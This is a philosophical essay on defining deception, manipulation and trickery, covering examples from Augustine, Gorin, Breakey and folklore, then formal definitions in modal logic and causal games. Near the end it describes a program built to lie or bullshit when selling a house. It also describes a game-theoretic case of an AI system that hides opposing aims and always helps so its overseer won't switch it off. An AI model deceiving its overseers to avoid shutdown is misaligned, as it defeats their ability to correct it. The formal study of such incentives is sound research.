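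Some customers might reason, though, that a company would save its most calming colour for its most powerful tranquilliser. If the company was counting on them to think this, it deceived them, but it only manipulated customers who simply felt that the blue ones would work. Similarly, a buyer who took the smell of pine as a sign of new woodwork would be deceived if the seller was counting on that inference. This result is slightly untidy, but it explains why people hesitate over these cases and not over the jingle. The evidence condition also gives the more plausible verdicts on the shopkeeper and the surgeon. Their targets rely on a sign or a form as a reason for the false belief, so both men deceive if they wanted that result.

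Fallis also rejects the claim about moral weight. He argues that if it were correct, much of what happens on the internet would be a moral improvement over old-fashioned deception. This argument is a little hasty, because Cohen says only that deceiving is normally worse, and a small wrong done to millions of people may add up to a large one. Still, if a shopping site can get people to overrate a product either by lying about it or by arranging the page cleverly, and they lose the same amount of money either way, the second method doesn't seem much of an improvement.

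### Planted evidence and poor judgment

In 2024, Krstić returned to the dispute and rejected what he regarded as the strongest version of the argument for non-deceptive manipulation. In this version, behaviour is manipulative and not deceptive if it compromises the target's reasoning, and deceptive and not manipulative if it exposes her to misleading evidence that justifies her false belief. Krstić therefore also rejected this reason for giving up the traditional definition, under which the company and the owner of the house deceive people if they intentionally give them false beliefs.

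Cases of gullible people are good support for part of this. A swindler may send thousands of people a letter about a fortune left by a dead uncle in Nigeria, knowing that only the most credulous will reply. The letter doesn't justify anyone in believing that the fortune exists. He may also claim that the offer expires in an hour, so that they won't stop to think. He is then both giving them false information and disturbing their judgment, and he obviously deceives those who believe him. A definition that required the evidence to justify the belief would imply that the more foolish a person is, the harder it is to deceive her. So compromised reasoning doesn't prevent an act from being deceptive, and the argument Krstić attacks fails.

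It doesn't follow that intentionally causing a false belief is always enough for deceiving, because the surgeon case is still a problem for that claim. A defender of the traditional definition has to say either that the surgeon deceives Ben or that the definition needs something like the evidence condition. With that condition, the jingle and most sales of the blue pills no longer count as deception, whatever the seller intended.

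Describing the deceiver's intention more fully, as the reconstructed condition for trickery did, does not remove the need for the extra condition. A fuller description distinguishes the surgeon, who intends Ben to believe in vampires as a result of an operation, from the author, who intends him to believe in them because he has read the book and taken its arguments seriously. But it can't tell us whether a plan has succeeded. Suppose the author leaves his book beside Ben's bed. Ben trips over it in the dark, hits his head, and wakes up convinced that there are vampires in England. The author intended Ben to have this false belief, intended him to get it from evidence, and caused it by putting the book there. The plan was also covert, since Ben knew nothing of it. Yet the author has not deceived Ben, because Ben never opened the book. A definition of deception therefore needs a condition on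 how the target actually came to hold the belief, however many nested beliefs and intentions it includes.

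## Persuasion cases: good arguments, bad arguments and true conclusions

Ben ended up with a false belief. If a man instead persuades a woman of something true, he hasn't deceived her about it on the traditional definition, whatever methods he used, but he may still have tricked her into believing it. On the reconstructed condition for trickery, he tries to trick her if he intends her to reach a result by a certain route and believes that she would have reason to distrust that route if she knew of this intention. People often argue dishonestly for things they sincerely believe, so persuasion is a good way to illustrate the difference between deceiving and tricking.

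### Telling a lie so that someone will believe the truth

Augustine describes a speaker who wants to keep a friend away from bandits on a road. The friend distrusts him, so he says there are no bandits there, expecting the friend to conclude that there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Fallis, calls such a statement an "altruistic lie". It classes the statement as untruthful but not deceptive, and therefore not a lie on the traditional definition.

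Let p be "there are bandits on the road", with the speaker as a and the friend as b. If the plan works, the friend has three beliefs:

- B(b, p)
- B(b, B(a, p))
- B(b, I(a, B(b, ¬p)))

Only the third, which concerns the speaker's intentions, is false. The plan depends on it, so the statement is non-deceptive only if one asks only about the bandits.

Under Jennifer Lackey's definition of lying, which the encyclopedia also quotes, the kind speaker is a liar. Lackey requires only that liars state something they believe is false and intend to be deceptive in doing so. She counts concealing information as being deceptive, and the kind speaker conceals his goodwill.

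The speaker has also tricked his friend. If the friend knew the plan, he would know that the speaker wanted him to believe in the bandits. Since he distrusts the speaker, this would give him a reason to doubt that there were any.

A trick of this kind might not need any false belief. Suppose the friend has noticed that whatever this man says about roads is usually wrong, so he assumes the opposite, with no opinion about why. The speaker knows this and says that there are no bandits, and the friend correctly concludes that there are, as the speaker wanted. The friend has no view of the speaker's intentions, but his rule was reliable only as long as the speaker wasn't choosing his words to exploit it. It seems a stretch to say that the friend tacitly believed that nobody was exploiting his rule, although people can believe things they have never thought about, as Schiffer's Oxford dons did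 about Mussolini. If he has no such belief, the speaker has tricked him without deceiving him about anything.

### Bad arguments for true conclusions

A false premise can also lead someone to the truth, as Bob's remark about motor oil did. Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* borrows an example from Carol Rovane. You always take your umbrella when your housemates take theirs. Someone who wants you to take yours removes all the others from the stand, so you conclude that your housemates have taken theirs, and you take yours too. If it rains that afternoon, you were right to take it even though you were wrong about your housemates.

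A fallacy with true premises is a harder case. Suppose an engineer has calculated that a footbridge is unsafe. Her neighbour couldn't follow the calculation, so she tells him that a bridge in that condition always has rusty bolts, that this bridge has rusty bolts, and that it must therefore be unsafe. Everything she says about the bridge is true. But the argument is invalid, because plenty of safe bridges have rusty bolts too, and she knows it. The neighbour accepts the argument and stays off the bridge.

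She may have deceived him about the argument, though not about the bridge. Let s be "the rusty bolts show that the bridge is unsafe". If she believes s is false, B(a, ¬s), intends him to believe s, I(a, B(b, s)), and causes him to believe it, B(b, s), then this is deception under the traditional definition. He probably also believes that she accepts the argument, B(b, B(a, s)), which would be a second false belief.

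But the neighbour may have neither belief. He may infer the danger from the bolts without considering whether one proves the other, or what the engineer thinks of the inference. He need not believe s to do this. If every inference required a further belief that its premises supported its conclusion, using that belief would require another, and nobody would ever finish reasoning. So the engineer may have tricked him without deceiving him, provided the description of her plan includes her low opinion of the argument. He would have good reason to distrust the argument if he knew she thought it worthless.

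Claudia Mills's account fits the engineer, because she offers a bad reason disguised as a good one. Noggle's early account fits less easily, because by the engineer's own standards her neighbour ends up with a true belief and a sensible desire to stay off the bridge. Gorin objects in a note that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, which aims at behaviour that the manipulator thinks is well supported. Noggle could answer that the engineer gets her neighbour to attend to the bolts as if they settled the matter, which falls short of his standard for attention. Massimo Renzo's account covers the case without this defence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a manipulator can make someone do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

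Gorin's own example of this kind concerns a doctor, Rasmussin, and his patient, Ms Jackson. She is ninety, has at most six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't life-threatening. Rasmussin thinks the treatment would be futile and doesn't intend to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He could tell her that 90% of patients survive the treatment. Instead he tells her, just as truthfully, that 10% do not, and she decides it is too risky.

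They agree that she shouldn't have the treatment, but Rasmussin doesn't share her reason. She also has a false belief unrelated to percentages. She thinks she turned down a treatment she could have had but, as Gorin points out, Rasmussin had already decided to refuse it. He needs her to believe she had the choice if she is to stay on good terms with him, so he has deceived her about it.

In another of Gorin's examples, a doctor uses the same effect on a severely depressed patient to help her make the decision that fits her own considered judgment. Gorin thinks this is manipulative but not wrong. Whether it is a trick depends on whether the doctor thinks the wording would still work if the patient knew why he had chosen it.

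### Good reasons in the hands of a manipulator

Gorin argues that manipulation can also work without falsehoods, fallacies or biases. He disputes the view that it always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities, which include the ability to revise beliefs logically and to act on one's judgment about what one has most reason to do.

In Gorin's first counterexample, a presidential candidate, Jones, quotes Scripture to religious conservatives, although he is very sceptical about all of it. Jones relies on them to infer that he is like them and to treat this as a reason to vote for him, so he hasn't bypassed their reason. A defender of the view therefore has to say that he subverted it, and Gorin considers several things this might mean.

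It might mean putting people into a state in which they can't think properly, as officials do when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill that will increase their own power. But Rasmussin doesn't do this, because he uses a bias that Ms Jackson already has. Or it might mean preventing someone's reason from performing its function of serving her own ends. Gorin answers with the case of Jacques, who firmly believes that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. His reasoning worked as well as it ever had, given what he believed and wanted.

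One could object that the job of reason is to respond to the reasons there really are, and that Jacques was wrong to think he had a reason to die. Gorin has two further examples for anyone who makes this objection. In one, a man plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. To gain her trust, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and facts she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie.

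In Gorin's other case, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming but knows that she can't win on it. On every other issue she adopts the most popular position and argues for it persuasively. She wins and starts cutting emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may even be the right ones. He concludes that people can be manipulated into doing what they have good reason to do, and into doing it for those reasons.

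Both examples involve more ignorance than this conclusion suggests. Gorin says the woman had good reason to trust her adviser, since he was never going to be there to tell the lie. But he intended to tell it, and she would have stopped trusting him if she had known. So he tricked her into trusting him. It doesn't follow that he tricked her into accepting his arguments, which were sound whatever he was planning. Gorin thinks the good choices she made on his advice also resulted from manipulation. On the trickery condition, this is true only of the choices she made because she trusted him.

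Green's voters didn't know the main thing she intended to do in office. They had good reasons to support her other policies, but they were choosing a president, and she hid something that most of them would have counted heavily against her. It is hard to agree that she didn't hinder their reasoning at all. Gorin has shown that manipulators can use good arguments, but it is less clear that they can do so without making their targets less able to judge the matter.

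### Whether engaging someone's reason is enough

According to Kamphorst and Kalis (2014), in *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*, Dennett (2012) argues in *Erasmus* that influencing someone's decision is not manipulative so long as her rationality is involved. They reply that this is at best incomplete, because many things that other people can alter will always implicitly influence a person's rational decisions, and so affect which reasons she endorses. They conclude that an appeal to rationality alone can't distinguish manipulation from mere influence.

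If "involved" means only that the target reasons her way to the result, the view also fails because nearly every trick in the reconstructed sense exploits the target's reasoning. Jones's voters reasoned, and so did the forger's customer and Andrew when he bought the Cadbury shares.

Why Evolution Is True's *The Atlantic denies the existence of free will* (2025) quotes Dennett as saying that there has always been an arms race between persuaders and their targets. Folklore is full of innocents who fall for sharp talkers, and he regards these stories as part of the defence we pass on to our children. This suggests a better version, in which influence is acceptable if it involves the target's reason and she has a fair chance to defend herself. This would exclude the forger, who hides what his customer would need to know. It might still allow Rasmussin's choice of words if he explained the effect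 first. Kamphorst and Kalis's title suggests that they would object even then, and they have a point, because knowing about a bias doesn't always remove it. But if the doctor openly explains what he is doing and it still works, it shouldn't be called a trick.

### Sound arguments and hidden motives

James is a harder case for a trickery account. Suppose his arguments are sound, Jacques can assess every step for himself, and James hides that he hopes to inherit. If Jacques found out, he would have an excellent reason to avoid his cousin and to recheck the arguments. But the arguments would be as good as before, so he would have no reason to give them up. James therefore doesn't meet the condition, so a trickery account has to say that he didn't trick Jacques into atheism.

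James may well have deceived Jacques about his motive, though. He did if he wanted Jacques to think that he was arguing out of a disinterested concern for the truth, and Jacques did think so. In that case James deceived Jacques without tricking him, at least about God. The engineer's fallacy, by contrast, may have been trickery without deception.

Many people will still say that James manipulated Jacques. Gorin explains this by saying that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. James used good arguments because they would work, and would have used horoscopes if Jacques had believed in them. This seems right about James, but it concerns what he would have done and doesn't change how Jacques actually reasoned. What James did is worse than most tricks, so we don't need to call it a trick to condemn it.

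A hidden motive does make for a trick when the target's inference depends on it. In the same draft, Gorin describes Carlos, who has had a bad performance review and tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the company's distribution was brilliant. They both believe this, but he would have said it even if he had thought her work incompetent. He wants her to like him, and he knows that she probably won't if she sees that this is all he wants. Lucinda treats the compliment as evidence of sincere admiration. Carlos has told her nothing false about her work, but he has tricked her into warming to him and deceived her about why he praised her.

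Jacques might also have relied on James in a less obvious way, by assuming that James wasn't leaving out the best replies. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines this possibility with a well-meaning persuader. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. She offers him only what she takes to be sound arguments for a true conclusion.

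Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and thinks it is usually wrong. It occurs only if Bob has no compelling reason to expect Anna to hold such facts back. Jurors, for example, know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, customers know that a salesman won't list the product's faults, and nobody expects a science teacher to bring up conspiracy theories. Anna is also innocent if she has only ten minutes and spends them on the points she thinks most important, or if she leaves the facts out just to save time and isn't trying to win Bob over.

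If Bob knew what Anna was doing, he would have reason to suspect that her case was weaker than it looked. So she meets the condition for trickery, even though she believes everything she says and wants Bob to believe the truth. She also deceives him if she intends him to think she has told him everything she knows that he would consider relevant. Breakey observes that people are more persuasive when they present themselves as frank and fully informed, so many persuaders will want their hearers to think they have heard everything relevant. Advocates with a selfish motive are more likely to have left something out, but Anna's case shows that people without one can do so too.

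### Briar patches and kittens

Some of the best-known tales in the folklore that Dennett had in mind are about a captive who talks his way out. In one that Joel Chandler Harris published in the nineteenth century, Brer Fox has caught Brer Rabbit and is wondering how to kill him. Rabbit says that Fox may roast him, hang him or skin him, but begs him not to throw him into the briar patch. Fox wants to hurt him as much as possible, so he throws him in. Rabbit, who grew up among briars, escapes.

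Let p be "the briar patch is the worst thing that could happen to Rabbit", with Rabbit as a and Fox as b. Rabbit believes ¬p and wants Fox to believe p. He does this by seeming afraid, which requires the third-order intention that Fox believe Rabbit believes p, written I(a, B(b, B(a, p))). Fox infers that the briars will hurt Rabbit most and, out of malice, throws him in. Fox reasons well, but from a false premise about what Rabbit fears. Rabbit has both deceived and tricked him. He needn't have lied, because begging someone not to do something isn't making a statement.

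People call this reverse psychology. It resembles the altruistic lie in that the target does the opposite of what the speaker seems to want, but Rabbit needs Fox to believe his plea is sincere, while the altruistic liar needs his friend to think he is insincere. If Fox had distrusted the plea, he would have had the fourth-order belief B(b, I(a, B(b, B(a, p)))) and gone back to thinking about the fire.

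Reverse psychology can also lead someone to a good result. Suppose the father who silently left a novel out for his contrary son had instead said, "I'd rather you didn't read that." If the boy picks it up in defiance, he is acting on a false belief about what his father wants. The father's intention is again third order, with a desire as the innermost state. If the boy knew of this intention, he would see that there was nothing to defy, so this time his father has tricked him. If he then enjoys the book, his only false belief may be about his father, not about the book.

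Happé's "Strange Stories", the source of the captured soldier and his tanks, also include one about a woman selling kittens. She is fond of them and would never harm them, but she can't keep them all. A girl who has come to look at them isn't sure she wants one. The seller says that if nobody buys the kittens, she will have to drown them.

This is an ordinary lie, because the seller disbelieves what she says and wants the girl to believe it. The statement is about her own plans, so if d is "the seller drowns the unsold kittens", her intention is third order: I(a, B(b, I(a, d))). The seller wants the girl to infer that a kitten may die unless she takes it, feel sorry for it, and buy it. Pity would be appropriate if the threat were real. The inference is less secure, since somebody else might buy the kitten tomorrow, and the seller probably hopes the girl won't think of this.

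The girl may still buy a kitten even if she can see that the seller wants her to, and is trying to make her feel sorry for the kittens. She wouldn't buy one if she knew that the seller didn't mean what she was saying. As with other plain lies, the condition counts this as a trick only if the description of the seller's plan includes her disbelief in what she says.

Suppose another seller really does intend to drown any kittens she can't sell, and says so for the same purpose. The girl makes the same inference and feels the same pity, but she has no false belief. Learning more about the seller's intentions would only confirm what she had heard. She might reasonably complain about emotional blackmail, but she couldn't say anyone had tricked her.

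### Persuasion without deception or trickery

These cases suggest two conditions for a persuader a who wants to avoid both deceiving and tricking her target b:

1. There is no proposition s for which B(a, ¬s) and I(a, B(b, s)).
2. She doesn't believe that b would have reason to distrust the route to her conclusion if b knew how she intended it to work.

Rabbit and the kitten seller fail the first test. Carlos and the kind speaker also fail it, because it covers beliefs about the persuader as well as the subject under discussion. The engineer fails the second test even if her neighbour never forms an opinion about her argument. Anna also fails the second test, however good her arguments are.

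The second condition resembles Breakey's "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it can't work with the other person's understanding and consent. The test differs in requiring consent. The contrary boy wouldn't have consented to his father leaving the novel out for him, but he would have had no reason to distrust the novel.

The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes stricter conditions for persuasion in a deliberative democracy. According to the encyclopedia, he rules out appealing to reasons that the persuader doesn't accept and to emotions that she doesn't share. This rightly excludes Jones's appeal to Scripture, but it also excludes an atheist who tells a Christian, "I don't believe in your Bible, but it tells you to feed the hungry." Her openness about not sharing the premise seems enough to make the appeal acceptable, since the Christian can judge the argument for himself.

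Meeting both conditions doesn't make an influence rational. In another example from Gorin's draft, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other keeps drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of being drunk, and he is open about why. Eventually she relapses. He hasn't deceived or tricked her, but this isn't rational persuasion, which also requires the persuader to offer what he takes to be good reasons.

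One might object that hardly anyone persuades by reasons alone. The encyclopedia points out that graphic pictures of the effects of smoking can move people who learn nothing new from them, and that people who appeal to the Golden Rule ask others to imagine how something would feel. A doctor has to give the survival rate, the death rate or both, and if she gives both, one must come first. Kamphorst and Kalis's reply to Dennett supports this objection, since it implies that something other than the quality of the reasons always affects which ones people accept.

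This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that all influence except pure argument is manipulation. It is weaker against the two conditions, because they don't require the persuader to remove every other influence. A smoker who knows that a picture is there to frighten him has no reason to doubt that smoking damages lungs. The objection also doesn't excuse deliberate tricks. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into people. He pushes a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. He can't defend the push by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a doctor who has to put one figure first isn't entitled to choose the order that will confuse her patient.

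Some ordinary habits, such as dressing up for an interview, are harder to classify. The encyclopedia notes that dressing up provides little evidence of what someone is like from day to day, although it creates the impression that he always looks like this. A candidate who hopes the interviewers will believe that, and knows it is false, fails the first condition. But most candidates probably want only to show that they have made an effort, which they have, and the interviewers know that this is why they are wearing a suit.

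## Formal definitions in logic and game theory

Defining deception in symbols requires settling questions that ordinary words leave open. We can't tell from "He deceived her about the bridge" whether he thought the bridge was dangerous or had no idea, but a formula has to contain either B(a, ¬p), meaning that a believes p is false, or the weaker ¬B(a, p), meaning only that a doesn't believe p. One can also work out a formula's consequences step by step, and some of them may surprise the person who wrote it.

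Most of the formal definitions come from computer scientists who study artificial agents that may have to deal with dishonest ones. They usually start from the philosophers' definitions, so their formulas have trouble with many of the same cases.

### Lying, bullshit and deceiving in modal logic

Modal logic adds operators to ordinary logic for notions such as belief and obligation. B(a, p) and I(a, p), "a believes that p" and "a intends that p", are two of them. Writers on deception use several others:

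- C(a, b, p): a communicates p to b.
- E(a, p): a brings it about that p, in the sense that a is the decisive factor.
- O(p): it ought to be the case that p.

The sign ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

In 2010, Sakama, Caminada and Andreas Herzig defined lying as follows:

C(a, b, p) ∧ B(a, ¬p) ∧ I(a, B(b, p))

This formula expresses the traditional definition of lying. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* examines modal definitions of lying, and only this one meets all the conditions taken from the philosophical literature. Like the traditional definition, it counts Sarah as a liar but not Maximilian, the crime boss.

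The same three writers define bullshit, a term they take from Harry Frankfurt. A bullshitter says p without believing either p or ¬p. A consultant who earns more for a longer report may fill it with claims he has no view about, and he may not care whether his client believes them. If he does want her to believe them, this is "intentional bullshit":

C(a, b, p) ∧ ¬B(a, p) ∧ ¬B(a, ¬p) ∧ I(a, B(b, p))

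Michael fits this formula because he tells Gertrude that the bridge is safe without having any idea whether it is. Carson's wider account of lying requires only that the speaker not believe what she says. If nobody believes both p and ¬p, then ¬B(a, p) holds either because a believes ¬p or because a has no belief about p. So, as far as belief is concerned, Carson's account covers both lying and bullshitting as the formulas define them.

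Sakama and his co-authors also advise a dishonest agent to prefer bullshit to lying, because bullshit departs less from what the agent believes, and to prefer misleading someone with the truth to either. If the agent has to lie, it should tell the weakest lie that will work, since it must avoid contradicting that lie later.

Sakama later turned these distinctions into rules for a program. The program has one set of statements that it believes and another that it disbelieves or has no view about. To argue for a conclusion that its beliefs don't support, it can leave out some beliefs and use statements from the second set. Suppose it is selling a house with a cellar that floods. If it merely leaves out the flooding, it withholds information. If it adds that the last owners were happy there, without knowing anything about them, it bullshits. If it adds that the cellar has always been dry, it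 lies.

### What follows from O'Neill's definition of lying

Barry O'Neill's definition of lying is just C(a, b, p) ∧ B(a, ¬p). It doesn't mention an intention, because O'Neill derives one from his rules for communication. The derivation needs something like these three premises:

1. C(a, b, p) → I(a, B(b, B(a, p))). Anyone who communicates p intends the hearer to think that he believes it.
2. B(a, ¬p) → ¬B(a, p). Nobody who believes ¬p also believes p.
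3. ¬B(a, p) → B(a, ¬B(a, p)). Anyone who doesn't believe p believes that he doesn't.

A liar communicates p, so by the first premise he intends his hearer to think that he believes p. He believes ¬p, so by the other two premises he believes that he doesn't believe p. Therefore:

I(a, B(b, B(a, p))) ∧ B(a, ¬B(a, p))

If q stands for "a believes p", this becomes I(a, B(b, q)) ∧ B(a, ¬q). These are the two attitudes the traditional definition requires of a deceiver, so every liar is trying to deceive his hearer about his own beliefs. O'Neill concludes that lying is a kind of deceiving. But his own definition of deceiving also requires the hearer to end up with the belief, and people often see through lies, so the argument shows only that lying is a kind of attempted deceiving.

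The first premise is doubtful. Sarah tells Andrew that there is a bid and wants him to think she disbelieves it, so if the premise is true, she hasn't communicated the bid to him. The third premise is also close to a principle that Dennett rejects, since he denies that people automatically have beliefs about what they believe.

The review criticises O'Neill because his liar intends the hearer to believe something about the liar, rather than about the subject of the lie. That criticism is fair if the traditional definition is right, but Maximilian's case is a reason to think it isn't, and O'Neill's formula has the advantage of counting Maximilian as a liar.

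### The missing evidence condition

O'Neill defines deceiving as I(a, B(b, p)) ∧ B(a, ¬p) ∧ B(b, p), meaning that a intends b to believe p, a believes p is false, and b believes p. The definition doesn't require a to have caused b's belief, so a deceives b even if b already believed p and never noticed what a did.

Sakama and Caminada use the operator E to deal with this problem in their versions of Chisholm and Feehan's eight kinds of deception. In one version, a believes p is false, tells b that p, and brings it about that b believes p. In another, a brings about the same belief without telling b that p is false. The printed formulas join the parts with an arrow, as in B(a, ¬p) ∧ C(a, b, p) → E(a, B(b, p)). If the arrow is an ordinary "if … then", the formula is true of anyone who says nothing, so it seems better to read the arrow as "and".

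The review criticizes these eight definitions because none of them mentions evidence. This omission matters in the case of the surgeon who operates on Ben's brain to make him believe in vampires. The surgeon believes there are no vampires, doesn't tell Ben so, and causes Ben's belief. He therefore deceives Ben under the second definition, even if it also requires him to intend the result.

Two other definitions do include evidence. Andrew Jones and Babak Firozabadi's definition fits someone who wears a police uniform but isn't an officer. He causes people to believe he is wearing the uniform, and they conclude he is an officer because, under their society's rules, wearing it counts as a sign that he ought to be one. But this definition doesn't require intention, so it also counts an actor who goes out for lunch in costume as deceiving everyone who takes him for a policeman. Georg Meggle's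 definition requires intention, but it also requires the deceiver to communicate something, which seems to exclude Kant's householder and his packed bag.

The table compares these definitions with Sakama, Caminada and Herzig's formula for deceiving, which requires the deceiver to use evidence he believes. All five require a to disbelieve p, or at least not to believe it.

| Definition of deceiving | Must a intend b's belief? | Must b end up believing p? | Must there be evidence? | Can a deceive without communicating? |
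|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jones and Firozabadi | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meggle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sakama, Caminada and Herzig | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sakama and Caminada | In some versions | In some versions | No | Yes |

The best parts of these definitions are hard to combine, since b has to believe p *because of* the evidence, and an ordinary "if … then" can't express this. Meggle's formula includes the clause C(a, b, m) → B(b, p), where m is the evidence. In logic, a statement of this form is true whenever its second half is true. Suppose the author of the vampire book tells Ben what is in it, but Ben pays no attention and comes to believe in vampires only because he later hits his head. The clause is true, although the evidence didn't cause his belief. A formal evidence condition therefore needs a way to represent causes.

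### Telling a deceiver from someone who is mistaken

These formulas describe speaker and hearer from the outside, but a hearer has to work out from her own beliefs whether someone is deceiving her. An early dialogue program did this by keeping a set of beliefs for each person it talked to. Each set contained further sets for what that person thought others believed.

David told this program that Mark wasn't there (p). If the program believes ¬p, its verdict depends on what it already believes about David.

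| The program's earlier belief about David | Its verdict |
|---|---|
| B(b, B(a, ¬p)): he thinks that Mark is there | He is trying to deceive it |
| B(b, B(a, p)): he thinks that Mark isn't there | He is sincere but mistaken |
| None | It can't tell |

If the program infers that David is deceiving it, it also infers that he wants to seem sincere, B(b, I(a, B(b, B(a, p)))). If it infers that he is mistaken, it also infers that he sincerely wants it to believe p, but it doesn't adopt his belief. Its designer admitted that the program would usually have no earlier belief to rely on, so it couldn't recognize most real cases of deception.

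The program could also recognise irony. Suppose it has just deleted one of David's directories, and Simon remarks that David will be happy. Let p now be "David will be happy". The program works out that Simon doesn't believe this, and that he expects the program to know he doesn't:

B(b, B(a, B(b, B(a, ¬p))))

The program reasons that a deceiver has to expect his disbelief to go unnoticed. Simon doesn't expect that, so he can't be trying to deceive the program and must mean something else.

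This is usually good reasoning, but Sarah is an exception. She sent Charlie to tell Andrew that she doesn't believe in the takeover bid, so she expects Andrew to know this, and her plan depends on his knowing it. If Andrew reasoned like the program and found out that she expected him to know, he would decide that she was being ironic.

### Belief and intention in a causal game

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by how agents behave in a game, so that they can apply the words to artificial agents without claiming that these have minds. Their games come with a diagram showing which events and decisions affect which others, and what each player can observe. They use three definitions:

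- An agent believes p if she acts as though she knew that p was true, and would have acted differently had she known that it was false.
- An agent intends to influence something if that is her reason for deciding as she does. If she already had the effect she wanted, she would decide differently.
- a deceives b about p if a intends to bring about b's decision, b believes p, p is false, and a doesn't believe p.

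The last condition is ¬B(a, p), as in Carson's definition of deceiving, so a player who has no idea whether p is true can still deceive.

Their main example comes from the theory of signalling games. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows which it is, but the attacker doesn't. The defender either defends or retreats, and the attacker sees this before deciding whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 if there is no attack. It also gets 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

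Suppose that the defender always defends, and that the attacker would attack only a defender who retreated. A weak defender gets 2 by defending and would get only 1 by retreating, because the attacker would then attack. A strong defender gets 3 by defending and would get 0 by retreating. Because both types defend, the attacker learns nothing about the defender's type from seeing it defend. She expects 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, so she holds back. Neither player can do better by changing plans alone, so this pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium.

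Let p be "the defender is strong". The attacker holds back, as she would if she knew p, and she would attack if she knew that p was false. She therefore believes p by the first definition, and she is wrong one time in ten.

The weak defender also has the required intention. If the attacker were never going to attack, the defender would retreat and get 3 instead of 2, so it defends only to prevent an attack. Finally, it would defend whether or not it was strong, so its behaviour gives no sign that it believes p. It therefore deceives the attacker.

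Ward and colleagues check the definition against two cases in which someone causes a false belief without deceiving. In one, a submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the other submarine gets the position wrong. This isn't deception, because the sender didn't intend the false belief. In the other, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time wrongly calls it in, and the player believes him. The umpire didn't deceive the player, because he believed his own call.

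More strangely, the first definition implies that the strong defender doesn't believe it is strong, even though it has just observed that it is, because it would have defended anyway. Any bluffer who behaves the same way whatever the facts will seem to have no beliefs about them.

The attacker also has a false belief only in a weak sense. Seeing the defender defend did not change the 0.9 probability she gave to its being strong. She may know that weak defenders defend too, and be acting on that probability. The weak defender has stopped her from learning the truth, which Chisholm and Feehan would call negative deception and Mahon would call keeping her in the dark.

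As stated, the three conditions also don't require a to have caused b's false belief. Suppose a burglar avoids only shops that have both a safe and an alarm, and he believes a false rumour that one shop has an alarm. The shopkeeper knows this and buys a safe to keep him away. She intends to influence his decision, he falsely believes that there is an alarm, and she doesn't believe it. But she has only taken advantage of his mistake, so it seems wrong to say that she deceived him about the alarm.

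### Whether the definition can register trickery

The definition requires a false belief, so it might seem to miss tricks that work without one. In one example, a man habitually believes the opposite of what an acquaintance says about roads, and has no opinion about whether anyone is exploiting this habit. The acquaintance uses it to warn him of bandits.

Let n be "nobody is exploiting my habit". The man turns back, as he would if he knew n. Suppose he would have gone on if he had known n was false. Then he believes n, by the definition of belief in the causal game. The acquaintance doesn't believe n, and he spoke to make the man turn back, so he has deceived the man about n.

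The same argument applies widely. Under the reconstructed condition for trickery, a trickster thinks his target would have reason to distrust the route if she knew his plan. If he is right, and that reason would have changed her decision, then she acts as though he had no such plan and so counts as believing that he has none. The definition can cover such tricks only by treating them all as deceptions about the trickster's plan.

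This removes the useful distinction between someone who has never considered whether a plan exists and someone who has mistakenly decided that it doesn't, since both may act the same way. The definition also doesn't cover a trick that produces a feeling, such as Carlos's attempt to make his boss like him, until the feeling affects a decision.

An earlier proposal by the same writers does without belief and intention altogether. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an *incentive* to deceive. Like the test with an all-knowing ally, their definition depends on how information would change the target's decision. Roughly, a has an incentive to deceive b about some fact if two things are true:

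1. a has an incentive to influence b's decision, but would have none if b could observe the fact.
2. b decides differently from how she would if she could observe it.

In the main example, an AI system is equally likely to share or oppose its human overseer's aims, and she can't see which. The system always helps, because she would switch it off if it didn't. If she could see its aims, she would switch it off whenever they opposed hers, whatever it did. It therefore has an incentive to deceive her about its aims.

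Ward and colleagues prove that nobody has an incentive to signal a fact to someone who already observes it, and so nobody has an incentive to deceive her about it. This is plausible for deception, but it makes the definition miss tricks that work on attention, such as Jack reminding Jill of the possible lay-offs at her firm, which she already knows about. In other ways the definition is very broad, since it covers an agent who denies someone access to information that he doesn't have himself. For example, a man could count as having an incentive to deceive his sister because he wants to keep her from opening a letter that neither of them has read.

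### Reasoners of limited depth

Each further bluff about the captured soldier's tanks required the speaker to reason one step further than his target. Some models explicitly represent this difference in depth of reasoning.

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceiver, Donald, and an interrogator, Ivan. Before answering a question, Donald simulates what Ivan would conclude from each possible answer. He looks for an answer that would lead Ivan to a conclusion that Donald wants him to reach but believes is false. Under Sarkadi and colleagues' definition, Donald must have a model of Ivan's mind to deceive him, so a random answer that happened to mislead Ivan wouldn't be deception.

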